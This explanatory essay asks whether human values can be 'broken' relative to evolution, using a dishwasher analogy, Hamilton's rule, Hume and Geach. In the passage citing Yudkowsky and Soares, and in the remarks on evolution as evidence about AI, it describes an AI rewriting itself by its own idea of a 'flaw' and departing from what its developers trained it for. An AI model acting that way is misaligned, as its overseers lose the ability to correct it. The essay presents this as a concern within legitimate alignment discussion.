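# Can a person's values be broken? Genes, malfunction and the dishwasher analogy

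## The charge that values are broken, and the argument against it

A person's values are what they care about for its own sake. Some people think values can be broken, much like a dishwasher that leaves plates dirty, and they use biology to decide what counts as working properly. Their opponents answer that a person's values are whatever they are, and that "broken" means nothing until someone names a standard and shows why it matters. The dispute involves evolutionary biology, psychiatry and ethics, and much of the recent argument has taken place on blogs and discussion forums.

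The universal form of the charge is that everyone's values are faulty, because natural selection favours whatever spreads genes and nobody simply aims to spread their genes. The individual form is that one person's values are faulty because they differ from those of a typical human. Both forms appeal to evolution, so it is easy to slip from one to the other, but different people count as faulty under each. A couple who love their two children and use contraception to avoid a third have faulty values by the universal standard but not by the individual one. A man who cares only about how many descendants he has, and donates sperm at every clinic that accepts him, comes closer than almost anyone to meeting the universal standard, yet he is plainly abnormal compared with a typical human. Anyone who makes the universal charge therefore cannot use the typical human as an example of someone whose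 values work properly.

The universal charge rests on a mismatch that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, describes in his essay *Thou Art Godshatter*. Natural selection promotes genes only according to the number of copies they leave, yet it produced brains that invented condoms. A creature that cared only about inclusive fitness (roughly, the spread of copies of its genes, through relatives as well as offspring) would have sex only to reproduce. Yudkowsky treats the mismatch as something to explain. It becomes a charge only if someone adds that it is an error, and the economist Robin Hanson has described a way of thinking on which it would be. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* quotes a passage in which Hanson asks which of the influences that made you who you are you now embrace, and which you reject as "random" errors. At one extreme,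 a person endorses every accident that ever influenced a choice or an intuition. At the other, a person sees natural selection, working on genes and on culture, as their main origin and takes their core value from it. On this second view, a taste that does nothing to spread genes or culture would be an error.

Commenters have made the charge about one individual, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. In *How I Learned That I Don't Feel Companionate Love* (2025), Wentworth reported that he probably cannot feel the emotion that bonds partners and families, and he suspected a genetic fault in his receptors for the hormone oxytocin. One commenter compared this to being born without pleasure and thought that a repair, if one existed, would be urgent. Wentworth does not want the change. Under his follow-up, *But You'd Like To Feel Companionate Love, Right? … Right?* (2025), another commenter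 argued that he would presumably be better off with a working receptor, because the rest of his brain "evolved under the assumption" of one. The same commenter granted that evolution's goals are not identical to Wentworth's own.

### What the words mean

A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects how a body grows and works, and parents pass copies of it to their offspring. Natural selection is the process by which some genes become more common in a population than others because the bodies they help to build leave more copies of them. In Yudkowsky's example in *An Alien God*, genes spread among foxes if they make foxes good at catching rabbits, and among rabbits if they make rabbits good at escaping. The two processes work against each other, and nobody directs either. Genes have no desires, so "what genes would favour", a phrase that recurs throughout this dispute, is shorthand for the traits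 that tend to leave more copies of genes, or that did so among a person's ancestors.

Intrinsic values are the things people care about for their own sake. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast Clearer Thinking, contrasts money, which people value for what it gets them, with honesty, which at least some people value for itself. He regards intrinsic values as psychological facts that a complete enough analysis of someone's brain would in theory reveal.

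A desire is any pull towards having or doing something, and many desires are only for a means to something else. A patient with a viral cold may want antibiotics, and a doctor can correct that desire by explaining that antibiotics do not work on viruses. Finding fault with that desire does not require a theory of broken values. The hard cases are the desires that remain after such corrections, such as the patient's wishes to be well or to be with friends for their own sake.

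People disagree about how far a value has to be felt. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth proposed that people find out what they value by noticing what stirs yearning in them when they imagine it. Steven Byrnes, another AI alignment researcher, objected that this is closer to the everyday meaning of "desires". One commenter considered and endorsed helping sick friends as a value, but found the thought of shopping for a friend and delivering the groceries merely annoying. Another described a heroin addict who yearns for the drug above everything and wishes he didn't. Heroin is one of the addict's values if yearning is the test, but if the test is endorsement, his craving is a desire that conflicts with his values. The choice of test affects what the charge of broken values is about, and it comes up again in "Judging values by the person's own standards".

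A standard is a measure that a thing can meet or fall short of, and an external standard is one that does not come from the thing or person being judged. Some standards also have authority, meaning that they give someone a real reason to act. A standard can be external without having authority. For example, a kennel club can mark a dog down for the way its ears sit, and the fault is real by the club's standard, but an owner who keeps the dog for company has no reason to mind.

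### The argument in five steps

The case against the charge runs as follows.

1. To call a thing broken is to say that it falls short of a standard.
2. A machine's standard comes from the people who make or use it.
3. The standard offered for human values is what genes would favour.
4. That standard has no authority over the person.
5. So the person's values are not broken in any sense that gives the person a reason to change them.

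According to Premise 1, an object is broken only relative to some standard. A cracked bell fails as a bell but may work well as a doorstop. A commenter on Hanson's essay *You Are Not Your Values* took a stronger view, writing that words like "broken" and "harmful" are "inherently values talk", so that a charge of brokenness always expresses something that somebody cares about. Premise 1 allows for a standard that nobody cares about, which is why the argument needs a separate premise about authority.

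Premise 2 supplies the contrast with machines, which philosophers of technology describe in different ways. In *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, Vaesen (2006) says the usual view is that norms apply only to human agents, which would leave a device with no "ought" of its own. Vaesen defends a second kind of norm, found in statements about the artefacts themselves. "What makes a dishwasher broken" tests the first two premises.

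Premise 3 means something different in each form of the charge. In the universal form, the standard is the spread of genes itself, and "What natural selection favours and what people want" examines what that would demand of anyone. In the individual form, the standard is the design that human genes normally build, with the typical person as its model. This assumes that there is a design for values in particular, as there is for hearts and eyes, and "Whether genes contain a template for values" discusses whether there is one.

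The argument depends mostly on premise 4. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a thought experiment to show the premise's appeal. Someone offers to kill you now and use your atoms to make an entity that does everything possible for the inclusive fitness of your particular genes. If your final aim were to spread those genes, this would be about the best offer imaginable. Soares does not want it, though he would gladly make way for an entity that pursued what he would want on fuller reflection, partly because he would expect it to bring him back.

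Anyone who recoils from the offer has learned that the spread of their genes is not their final aim. A defender of the charge can answer that this is the fault in question, since a person with broken values would not care about the standard they break. Premise 4 depends on whether a standard can bind someone who is indifferent to it, which is discussed in "Why a biological fault need not be a reason to change".

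The oldest support for premise 4 comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he remarked that writers on morality describe what is the case and then, without notice, begin to state what ought to be the case. He asked for an explanation of the step. Philosophers now usually make the logical point that descriptive premises alone cannot yield a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Even if natural selection favoured people who wanted many children, nothing follows about whether a woman alive today ought to want many. It would follow that she ought to if we added that people ought to want whatever natural selection favoured, but that addition is itself a claim about what ought to be, and premise 4 denies it. The word "broken" makes the missing step easy to overlook, because a speaker can use it to report a departure from some pattern and to recommend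 a repair at the same time.

Hume's point still allows facts to give people reasons to act, if those facts bear on something they already care about. A man who wants to see his grandchildren grow up, for example, has a reason to stop smoking because smoking shortens lives. Hume's point shows only that nobody can derive a moral truth from biology alone, so moral truths may still exist.

A cruder mistake is to infer that something is good because it is natural. Greenberg, in another episode of Clearer Thinking, called this the naturalistic fallacy and asked why evolution would ever have favoured what is morally good. The commenter who argued from Wentworth's receptor did not make this mistake, because that argument was about what benefits Wentworth. But the commenter still needs to explain what counts as a benefit, and calling something "typical" does not do that.

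Step 5 is only the claim that a biological malfunction does not by itself give a person a reason to change what they care about. It is consistent with the view that a receptor, or a whole brain, can malfunction in a biologist's sense of the word.

### The standards that premise 3 leaves out

Premise 3 mentions only one standard, but the conclusion covers every sense of "broken" that would give the person a reason to change. It therefore follows only if no other standard could give such a reason. There are several candidates. Psychiatrists consider distress and harm, among other things, when they decide whether a desire is a disorder (see "How psychiatry decides that a desire is a disorder"). A person might also fall short of what they would want if they knew more and thought clearly.

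Hanson himself judges values by another standard. In *You Are Not Your Values* he compares values to clothes. People identify with what they wear, but if they find a large stain they can take the garment off and look for another. He thinks that people may have inherited "broken and misshapen values", and he blames faulty cultural processes rather than a departure from what genes would favour, so showing that genes have no authority does not answer his charge. On *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast he shares with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Hanson described the contents of the mind as things thrown there hastily and without careful thought, all of which a person should wonder about.

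One commenter on Hanson's essay argued that a person can criticise a value only by bringing it into conflict with another value they hold, so a kind of defect they do not care about will not move them. Another admitted to being out of line with evolution's aims and had no wish to be brought into line. The first argument still allows a person to find fault with one of their own values without using an outside standard. The psychologist Keith Stanovich builds on this possibility in a book summarised in *Notes on The Robot's Rebellion* (2018). He holds that showing a goal to be adaptive does not show it to be rational, which fits premise 4 well. He also holds that pursuing one's existing goals efficiently is not enough, and that people need to judge the goals themselves. They can do so only by means of other goals, which makes the process circular, and *Notes on The Robot's Rebellion* says it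 is "not really clear" what the integration Stanovich recommends amounts to.

The most ambitious alternative is moral truth. Moral realism, as *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* defines it, is the claim that there are true moral facts which nobody's attitudes make true. A realist who thinks it wrong to torture infants for fun thinks that it would be wrong even if everyone approved. Moral anti-realists deny that there are facts of this kind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes ethics without them as map-making with no territory, and he doubts two of the substitutes that anti-realists often reach for. One is a bare preference for having consistent values. The other is the wish to avoid a money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person holding what they started with and less money. (Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a little for each swap and end up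 back at tea.)

A realist can accept premise 4 and still think that somebody's values are at fault. In the comments on *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, a critic asked Wentworth about a sadist who loves torturing animals and whose parents and neighbours all taught him that it is wrong. Wentworth replied that the sadist would have practical reasons to hold back, such as keeping his friends. He added that in a world where basically all humans enjoyed torturing animals, they should, by their own values, do a lot of it. A realist would answer that everyone in that world had gone wrong. Both could agree that genes have no authority and still disagree about the sadist.

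However, appealing to the good does not free a person from evolution's influence. In another conversation on Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson argued to Callard that if a creature chooses by asking what is good, rather than by following its impulses, then selection will have shaped its concept of the good instead. "Human flourishing and moral truth as standards" considers whether people can still have reason to follow a standard with that history.

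## What makes a dishwasher broken

Suppose a dishwasher runs its full programme and the plates come out with egg still on them. The owner judges that the machine is broken and decides to ring a repairer. Premises 1 and 2 concern only the judgement. They cover whether a fault needs a standard and where a machine's standard comes from.

"Broken" can mean "in pieces" or "faulty". A stone split by frost is broken only in the first sense. Premise 1 uses the second sense, in which a dishwasher that leaves plates dirty is broken even if it is in one piece.

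The way the words "good" and "bad" work supports premise 1. In *Good and Evil* (1956), the British philosopher Peter Geach compared a red car with a good car. If you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together you know that it is a red car. You can't combine separate observations like this to learn that something is a good car, because nobody can tell that a thing is good before knowing what it is. "Big" works the same way, since a big flea is not a big animal. Geach concluded that "good" and "bad" always need a noun, even when the speaker leaves it out. A bad dishwasher is bad as a dishwasher, much as the cracked bell fails only as a bell.

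Geach was arguing against philosophers who held that some things, such as pleasure, are simply good. He complained that they never explained what "good" meant when it didn't modify a noun. His thesis covers every use of "good", and philosophers still dispute it. Sven Danielsson was defending it against objections fifty years later. Premise 1 requires only the much weaker claim that something is a bad dishwasher only by the standard for dishwashers, which someone who thinks pleasure is simply good can accept.

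In a phrase like "a good hygrometer", the noun has to convey what the thing is for. Geach says that a person who has never learnt that a hygrometer measures humidity does not really know what the phrase means, although they would know how to find out. Once they do know, their own tastes make no difference to what counts as a good one. Someone who cares nothing for cricket can still understand what makes a pitch good for batting, and you can call a man a good burglar without admiring him. This counts against the commenter on Hanson's essay who held that "broken" always expresses something that somebody cares about, since a technician who is indifferent to clean plates can diagnose a failed pump. But the commenter may be right indirectly, because dishwashers are for washing dishes only because some people wanted their dishes washed.

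In *Normativity* (2008), the MIT philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called some kinds of thing "goodness-fixing" because they carry their own standard. What it is to be a toaster, for example, determines what a toaster has to do to be a good one. Being a pebble sets no such standard, so there are no defective pebbles. *On Some Ways in Which A Thing Can be Good* (1992) begins with good dancers and good carpenters, who are good at doing something, and treats this as one of a great many ways of being good. When moral philosophers met at MIT to discuss *Normativity*, one question for debate, according to MIT News, was whether calling a person good is the same as calling a toaster good.

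If a kind sets its own standard, whether something belongs to it has to depend on what the thing is for, which can stay the same when the thing fails. If a machine had to get dishes clean to count as a dishwasher, one that failed to clean them would no longer be a dishwasher, and no dishwasher could be broken. We then need to know what makes it true that a dishwasher is for washing dishes.

### Where a machine's function comes from

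The maker's intention explains why a new dishwasher with a seized pump is faulty before anyone has plugged it in, and how the first dishwasher could have been faulty. But makers do not keep control of what their products are for. Pipe cleaners were first made for smokers, and children now bend them into animals. If a teacher's pipe cleaners will not hold a bend, the batch is bad, even if they would clean a pipe well.

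The user's purpose explains the pipe cleaner case, but if function depended on that purpose alone, things would lose their function too easily. If a family goes away for a month and nobody wants dishes washed, their dishwasher is still for washing dishes, and a pump that seizes while they are away has still failed.

Function may also come from the history of the type. Factories go on making dishwashers because earlier ones washed dishes and people bought more of them. On this account, that history gives a new dishwasher its function, whatever its own maker or owner intends. The family's holiday doesn't change that function, and the account also covers the pipe cleaners once they have been sold to schools for enough years. The first machine of any kind is a problem for this account, because it has no predecessors and so would have no function to fail at.

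All three accounts agree about an ordinary dishwasher in an ordinary kitchen, so premise 2 does not depend on which of them is right. However, premise 2 mentions only the people who make or use a machine, not the history of its type. This omission matters because living things have a history of copying and, as far as biologists can tell, no maker. If only a maker's intention could create a function, anyone who believed in genetic defects would have some reason to believe in a maker. Pruss (2004) argues along these lines in *Programs, Bugs, DNA and a Design Argument*. He rejects the quick argument that DNA must have a programmer because it is like a computer program, but he thinks the similarity between program bugs and genetic defects supports the existence of a highly intelligent designer.

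On the historical account, a part can be defective even if nobody designed it. It is faulty if it fails to do what earlier copies did that led to more copies. "Whether genes contain a template for values" discusses functions of this kind. Premise 2 should therefore allow that history can set a standard. This is a concession to people who think values can malfunction, because they no longer have to identify someone who intended human beings to value one thing over another.

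### When the maker, the user and the history disagree

Suppose the owner of a working dishwasher moves it to the garage and keeps paint tins in it. Two years later the pump seizes and nobody notices. The machine still serves the owner's purpose, because it stores paint as well as ever, but it has developed a fault by the standards of its maker's intention and the history of dishwashers. Geach's point about nouns explains why these judgments don't conflict, since the machine is now bad as a dishwasher and good as a cupboard.

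A manufacturer might also fit a part that stops the machine for good after five years, so that customers have to buy another. A machine that stops then is doing exactly what its maker intended, so by that standard a machine still washing dishes in its sixth year is faulty. This strange result suggests that working properly isn't only a matter of doing what the maker intended. If function depends on the history of the type instead, the machine and the part have conflicting functions. Customers bought earlier models because they washed dishes, so the machine as a whole is for washing dishes. But if money from replacements kept the model in production, the part's function is to stop the machine, and it works perfectly when it does so.

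The engineers who fitted the part may have done wrong, but that is a separate complaint. The case is a good reason to distinguish norms for artefacts from norms for engineers, as Vaesen does. Engineers can cheat their customers even when every component meets its specification, and honest, careful engineers sometimes make a defective machine.

Makers and owners can also disagree openly. A company might program its dishwashers to start only with its own brand of detergent tablet, while an owner wants to use cheaper ones. If the owner bypasses the check, he has improved the machine by his own standard and damaged it by the company's. Nobody could settle the disagreement by inspecting the machine. A court might rule on who has the right to alter it, but both standards would remain.

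### A defect and a reason to repair it

The owner with the paint tins can admit that the pump has failed and still have no reason to replace it. A museum that owns an early dishwasher may have good reason to leave a seized pump as it is. People can also have reason to alter a machine that has no fault. The parents of a new baby, for example, might pay someone to quieten a loud dishwasher that works properly.

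In these cases, whether there is reason to repair the dishwasher depends on whether the repair would serve somebody's interests. Interests go beyond what a person wants at the moment. An owner who has not noticed a leak under the floor still has an interest in repairing it, and so do the people in the flat below. If the owner ought to consider his neighbours, protecting their ceiling is a further reason for him to repair it. A dishwasher with a seized pump in an abandoned town is still defective, but there is no reason to repair it because nobody has a stake in it.

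Geach accepts that calling something a good knife influences someone's choice only if they want a knife. He adds that people who want a thing normally choose one they think is good. He considers this more than a rough generalisation, because we could not make sense of people who wanted knives and regularly chose ones they thought were bad. His remark helps explain why "it's broken" sounds so much like "fix it". Most people who own a dishwasher want a dishwasher, so someone who tells them it is broken is usually also advising them to fix it. A person whose values are called broken may have no such want, but the word still sounds like advice.

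In all these cases the interests belong to people, because a dishwasher has none. Suppose an engineer builds one with beliefs and desires, and it turns out that it wants to avoid washing dishes. It is a bad dishwasher, and its owner has a reason to change it. The dishwasher might also have a reason to change, for instance if it would rather wash dishes than go to the scrapyard. But being built to wash dishes does not seem to give it a reason by itself, since it could fully understand its function and not care about it.

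Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about artificial intelligence in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). One page, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, says that an AI that could rewrite itself would decide what to repair by "its current conception of what counts as a 'flaw'", and its builders might not like the results. They compare it to a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined, which would probably make the killer more dangerous rather than kinder. Another page, *Orthogonality*, imagines birds that find it correct to have a prime number of stones in a nest. One bird explains to another that aliens who ignore the number of stones are not mistaken about which numbers are correct. The aliens just don't care about correctness, and the "measuring stick" for it is in the birds.

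Both pages are mainly about what would move such a mind. A moral realist can accept their claims and reply that a mind may be unmoved by a reason it really has. *Orthogonality* treats human beings somewhat differently, granting in a footnote that it can make sense to tell another person that they value the wrong things, because the two of you may share ways of judging your own preferences. An argument of that kind might persuade a person who has never cared about their friends, yet have no effect on the dishwasher.

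### What carries over to people

To call a value good or bad, we need a noun that sets a standard, just as we do with a machine. Geach thought it senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event, because the word "event" is too empty to set one. The murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism, but a good fate for a man who wanted divine worship. "Value" looks almost as empty. If someone says that a woman's indifference to having children is a bad value, we have to ask what it is bad as. It may be bad as a means of spreading her genes but good as a guide to a life she will be glad to have lived.

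Malfunction also depends on a design, in bodies as in machines. *Human Values Are Contingent*, also from the supplement, points out that a robot arm works without blood, while a human arm would malfunction. Likewise, lacking some feeling could be a malfunction in a human being but not in a creature with a different design. If the human design does include that feeling, the biologist's diagnosis is correct and "broken" means something here, but it is still open whether the person has a reason to seek a repair.

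The analogy fails when we ask whose interests a repair would serve. The manufacturer who fitted the five-year part at least made money from it. Natural selection takes the manufacturer's place in the analogy, but neither it nor our genes have interests. A person has no owner either, so a repair could only serve the person and the people around them. A thief's victims have reason to want him to respect other people's property, much as an owner has reason to want a working dishwasher. The thief may also have a moral reason to change, but it would come from what he does to his victims, and he would have it even if his brain were working as natural selection shaped it to.

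By some standards, a fault might always come with a reason to act. In a comment on *Alienation and meta-ethics*, one reader imagined having most reason to promote helium but no motivation to do it. They would treat this as "motivational brokenness" and try to bring their motivations into line. Because that standard consists of what there is most reason to do, anyone who fails to meet it has a reason to act, whereas the dishwasher in the garage can be broken without anyone having a reason to fix it. The spread of genes is not a standard of that type unless someone can show that people have reason to promote it.

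Geach hoped to find another such standard in the idea of a human act. Anyone can do without a dishwasher, but everybody has to choose how to act, so he thought that calling something a bad human act must bear on people's choices whatever they want. But a standard for something people do need not bear on their choices in this way. A tennis stroke is a human act, and a player may not want to make a good one. Geach did not spell out what makes a human act good, and he admitted that it is much harder to get from "man" to "good man" than to take the same step with knives or hygrometers. "Human flourishing and moral truth as standards" considers whether anyone has managed it.

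## What natural selection favours and what people want

People who make the universal charge say that everyone's values are faulty because nobody simply aims to spread their genes. Someone with that aim would weigh helping relatives raise children against having more of their own. A childless woman whose help lets her sister bring up three more children may do more to spread her genes than a neighbour who has one child. Biologists compare such cases using a measure called inclusive fitness.

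### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* gives his rule in its simplest form. A gene for a social behaviour spreads if

rb > c

where c is what the behaviour costs the individual who performs it, b is what the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. Costs and benefits are usually counted in offspring.

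The r in the rule is the chance that a relative shares a rare gene variant you carry. It is 1/2 for a full sister, 1/4 for a half-sister and 1/8 for a first cousin. This differs from the total share of DNA that two individuals have in common. Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* that chimpanzees share 95% of your genes, but that the variation within a population is what matters.

Suppose a bird gives up one chick of her own to help her full sister raise three extra chicks. Then rb is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 and c is 1, so a gene that disposes birds to help like this will spread. If she helps a half-sister instead, rb is only 0.75 and the gene will become rarer. Counting copies gives the same answer. Each of the bird's own chicks has a one in two chance of inheriting a rare variant from her, and each of her full sister's chicks has a one in four chance of carrying it. By helping, she loses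 half a copy on average and gains three quarters of one.

Some long-tailed tits care for chicks that are not their own. In *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, a long-term study, Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) found that these helpers survive less well as a result.

Hamilton also turned the idea into a score for an individual, called inclusive fitness, which *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017) sets out. It is the number of the individual's own offspring, minus the neighbours' effect on that number, plus the individual's effects on the neighbours' offspring, each multiplied by r. If a bird raises four chicks, one of which survived only because a neighbour fed it, and her help lets her full sister raise three extra chicks, her inclusive fitness is 4 − 1 + 1/2 × 3 = 4.5.

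Biologists disagree about how widely these calculations apply. According to *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, whether the rule always holds depends on how one defines the costs and benefits. The individual score also assumes that everyone's effects simply add up, and often they don't. In Birch's example, an animal that gives an alarm call reveals its position to predators, so it benefits less from the calls of others. He thinks the assumption is nearly true when selection works on very small differences, and that most complex adaptations may have arisen in that way. (An adaptation is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors to reproduce.)

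Biologists who explain how an adaptation improved over many generations need a standard of improvement. Birch also argues that inclusive fitness provides one, which gives the universal charge the standard that premise 1 requires. But he distinguishes using fitness as a standard of improvement from claiming that organisms come close to maximising it, and he is sceptical of that claim.

### What it means to say that genes want something

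In *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote about genes as if they had conscious aims. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* quotes his condition for doing so, that we could always translate the "sloppy language back into respectable terms". For example, the claim that our genes want us to love our children means that gene variants that led our ancestors to care for their children left more copies than variants that did not. Such claims are about the past, and *Adaptation executors* calls evolution a "historical-statistical macrofact" about which ancestors reproduced.

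Translating the claim also shows that a person's genes need not all "want" the same thing. A gene drive is a stretch of DNA that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring, so it can spread even if it harms the organism. Other genes in the same body would leave more copies if they suppressed it. Anyone who says we ought to want what our genes want would have to say which genes they mean.

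### Why selection built many desires instead of one

We can imagine a creature whose only desire is to spread its genes. Yudkowsky argues that it would not starve for lack of a separate desire for food, as people sometimes object, because it would eat if it knew that it had to eat to reproduce. It would also give up sweets as soon as they threatened its survival. A grandmother of this kind would look after her grandchildren until illness made her more of a burden than a help, and then kill herself. Since such creatures are possible in principle, we need to explain why selection did not produce them.

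In Yudkowsky's explanation, early brains could not work out that eating sugary food in autumn would help an animal put on fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. But an animal that found fruit delicious only had to learn how to get more of it, so selection favoured brains that found such things rewarding. Animals must do more than eat to reproduce, so other rewards evolved too, for building nests, driving off rivals, helping siblings, forming alliances and having sex.

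Much later, some of our ancestors became able to plan far ahead. They used this ability to get the food, sex and status they already wanted. This was a much smaller change than replacing all those wants with a single one, and selection works by small changes. Our ancestors also couldn't have aimed at inclusive fitness, because nobody had the concept before the twentieth century. Even with the concept, someone who tried to maximise their inclusive fitness without knowing, for example, why returning favours helps would have done badly.

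The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. An agent has one opportunity, such as a chance to eat, and can accept or reject it. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. The true probability of success is p if the agent accepts and q if it rejects, but the agent has only imperfect evidence about each, which it turns into estimates by a single all-purpose rule. It values success at 1 and the act of eating, for its own sake, at y. It therefore eats whenever

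y + (estimate of p) > (estimate of q).

If the estimates are perfect, the best value of y is zero. The agent then cares only about success and eats exactly when eating improves its chances. But if the agent handles its evidence imperfectly, it will almost always do better with some other value of y. Suppose it has seen many good harvests and underestimates the danger of famine. It puts its chance of reproducing at 0.70 if it eats and 0.72 if it doesn't, but the second figure is really 0.65. If it cares only about success, it leaves the food. With y at 0.05, it compares 0.75 with 0.72 and eats, which raises its real chance of reproducing from 0.65 to 0.70.

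Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust desires more easily than it can improve the estimates. It can easily make people like carrots a little more, since those with the more useful taste leave more offspring, but it is far harder to build a brain that is born knowing what vitamin A does for the body. Likewise, selection can adjust the strength of sexual desire much more easily than it can supply the knowledge that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a birth.

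Given how little our ancestors knew, wanting food and sex for their own sake spread their genes better than wanting only to spread their genes would have. This is a difficulty for the claim that everyone's values are broken, because selection favoured the desires that the claim counts as faults.

The title of another Yudkowsky essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, comes from a phrase the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides used to express the general lesson. An organism does what its adaptations lead it to do in its present surroundings, and nothing inside it checks whether this produces more copies of its genes. Tooby and Cosmides imagine a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. They think it is a mistake to ask how this increases her fitness, and that we should instead ask what mechanism gives people a taste for salt and how it served the body's needs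 when it evolved.

### Sweet food and contraception

A strong taste for sugar and fat led people to food they needed fifty thousand years ago, when both were scarce, but now it leads them to ice cream. *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds adjusted themselves to promote fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. Yudkowsky compares taste buds to a cross-head screwdriver, which does not change shape when held against a slotted screw.

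Yudkowsky separates the cause of a taste for sugar from its consequence and its meaning. The cause is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar, ate fruit and reproduced. The consequence today may be that a person gains weight, goes on fewer dates and has fewer children. The meaning of eating chocolate, he says, is "between you and your moral philosophy". He likes chocolate but wishes it were less harmful, and he would be happy for someone to redesign either the chocolate or his own biochemistry. He would welcome either change because he likes chocolate and dislikes harm, not because a taste for sugar helped his ancestors to reproduce.

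Contraception separates sexual desire from reproduction even more clearly. Sex felt good to our ancestors and often led to children. But the pleasure does not depend on whether a child is possible, so people can use condoms and still get what they desire. If sexual desire were a desire to reproduce, contraception would frustrate it.

Kaj Sotala disputes what this example shows about human desires as a whole. In *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* (2023), he argues that sexual desire was never enough to keep a family line going, because a baby dies if nobody looks after it. People also want to have children, and want to protect them, for their own sake. Limiting family size is not new either. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide, according to fieldwork Sotala cites. Foragers tend to have smaller families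 than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. He concludes that people evolved to weigh children against other things and still do. In a 2022 survey he cites, 22% of people neither had nor wanted children.

A commenter replied that desires can stay the same while their effects change. People still want sex, children and much else, but together these desires now produce fewer children than before. Sotala accepted this. His evidence refutes the cruder claim that people once cared about reproducing and contraception made them stop. It does not refute the narrower claim, because a couple who enjoy sex while using contraception satisfy an evolved desire without any of the effects that explain why it evolved.

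### The offer to replace you

Soares also describes a gentler version of his offer to kill you and turn your atoms into something that spreads your genes. In this version, you live but lose your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art. You would instead get a module that did the job the enjoyment evolved to do, such as making you settle in safe places with plenty of food, but with better foresight. In case potential partners would find you dull, the offer includes a boost to your attractiveness that exactly makes up for it. Soares would still refuse, and he invites anyone else who objects to ask whether their objection really comes from counting their future relatives.

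Refusing the original offer shows that spreading your genes does not outrank all your other aims, but you may still care about having descendants. A man may badly want grandchildren and refuse because he also wants to be there to know them. Someone who would not agree to die for any replacement learns little from the original offer about how much their genes matter to them. They would learn more from the gentler version, because nobody has to die in it.

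Soares separates love of one's children from concern for one's genes by asking what you would think if your children gave up their biological bodies and continued in silicon. Most parents would probably not think that nearly everything of value had been lost if they believed their children were still alive and happy. If so, they love their children regardless of what the children are made of.

Selection helped to produce the fear of death and the love of scenery that lead people to refuse, so refusing doesn't show that someone has escaped evolution's influence. The test also reveals only what people want, so it cannot establish that they are right to want it.

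### Whether humans have done badly by evolution's measure

Jacob Cannell disputes the premise, granted so far, that people fall short of the standard of spreading genes. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he measures a species' success by how many copies of its genes it has made, and estimates that humans score more than ten thousand times as high as a typical species of great ape. He argues that if human desires had become useless for reproduction, we should expect to find the remains of species that became intelligent and then died out because they stopped having young.

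Cannell, Soares and Sotala treat human evolution as evidence about whether an artificial intelligence will pursue the aim its developers trained it for, but their claims about people do not depend on whether it does.

Cannell defended his view in a written dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), against a writer who uses the name TekhneMakre. TekhneMakre pointed out that few men are very interested in donating sperm, and that many people who could raise children avoid pregnancy. Cannell replied that some men go to great lengths to father children through donation, and that individual failures are irrelevant because in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce. TekhneMakre agreed that a few prolific donors probably aim at something like fitness, but thought they were very rare.

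Cannell compares humanity with other species, while TekhneMakre compares what people do with what they could do if they tried. A couple who stop at two children belong to a very successful species, but they also have far fewer children than they could. Cannell's figures are good evidence against the claim that human values have been a disaster for human genes, but they do not show that any particular person wants what would spread their genes.

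TekhneMakre and Cannell also disagreed about what to count. TekhneMakre argued that selection within a species favours variants that increase their *share* of the population, even if the total falls. Suppose 100 animals in a herd of 1,000 carry a variant that makes them greedy, and offspring are genetic copies of their parents. The greedy animals overgraze, so the others leave an average of only 0.90 offspring each, while the greedy ones leave 0.95. The next generation has 810 ordinary animals and 95 greedy ones. The greedy variant has fewer copies, but its share has risen from 10% to about 10.5%. If this continues, the variant can take over the herd while the herd dies out. Cannell answered that groups and species compete as well, so selection also acts against variants that ruin them. TekhneMakre accepted this but thought competition within species was mainly responsible for shaping human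 beings.

Katja Grace proposes a still broader measure in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*. She suggests that natural selection, in its widest sense, favours whatever tends to exist, and that humanity may do extremely well by that measure if it spreads to other galaxies. One commenter objected that selection doesn't work this way, since it can favour individuals that drive their own group to extinction. Another asked about descendants who replaced their DNA with some other technology. They would be failures if we said selection had always rewarded DNA, but successes if we said it had rewarded anything that copies itself. The commenter doubted that either description was the correct one, because both fit everything that has happened so far.

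### Whether fitness is a target at all

If evolution does not aim at fitness, human values cannot be failing to meet that aim. Sotala uses the example of peppered moths to argue that evolution has no such aim. Pale moths were common in England until soot blackened the trees. Dark moths then became harder for birds to see, so they spread. After the air became cleaner, pale moths took over again. Sotala describes selection as favouring pale colouring, then dark, then pale, and fitness as a measure of how strongly it favoured each.

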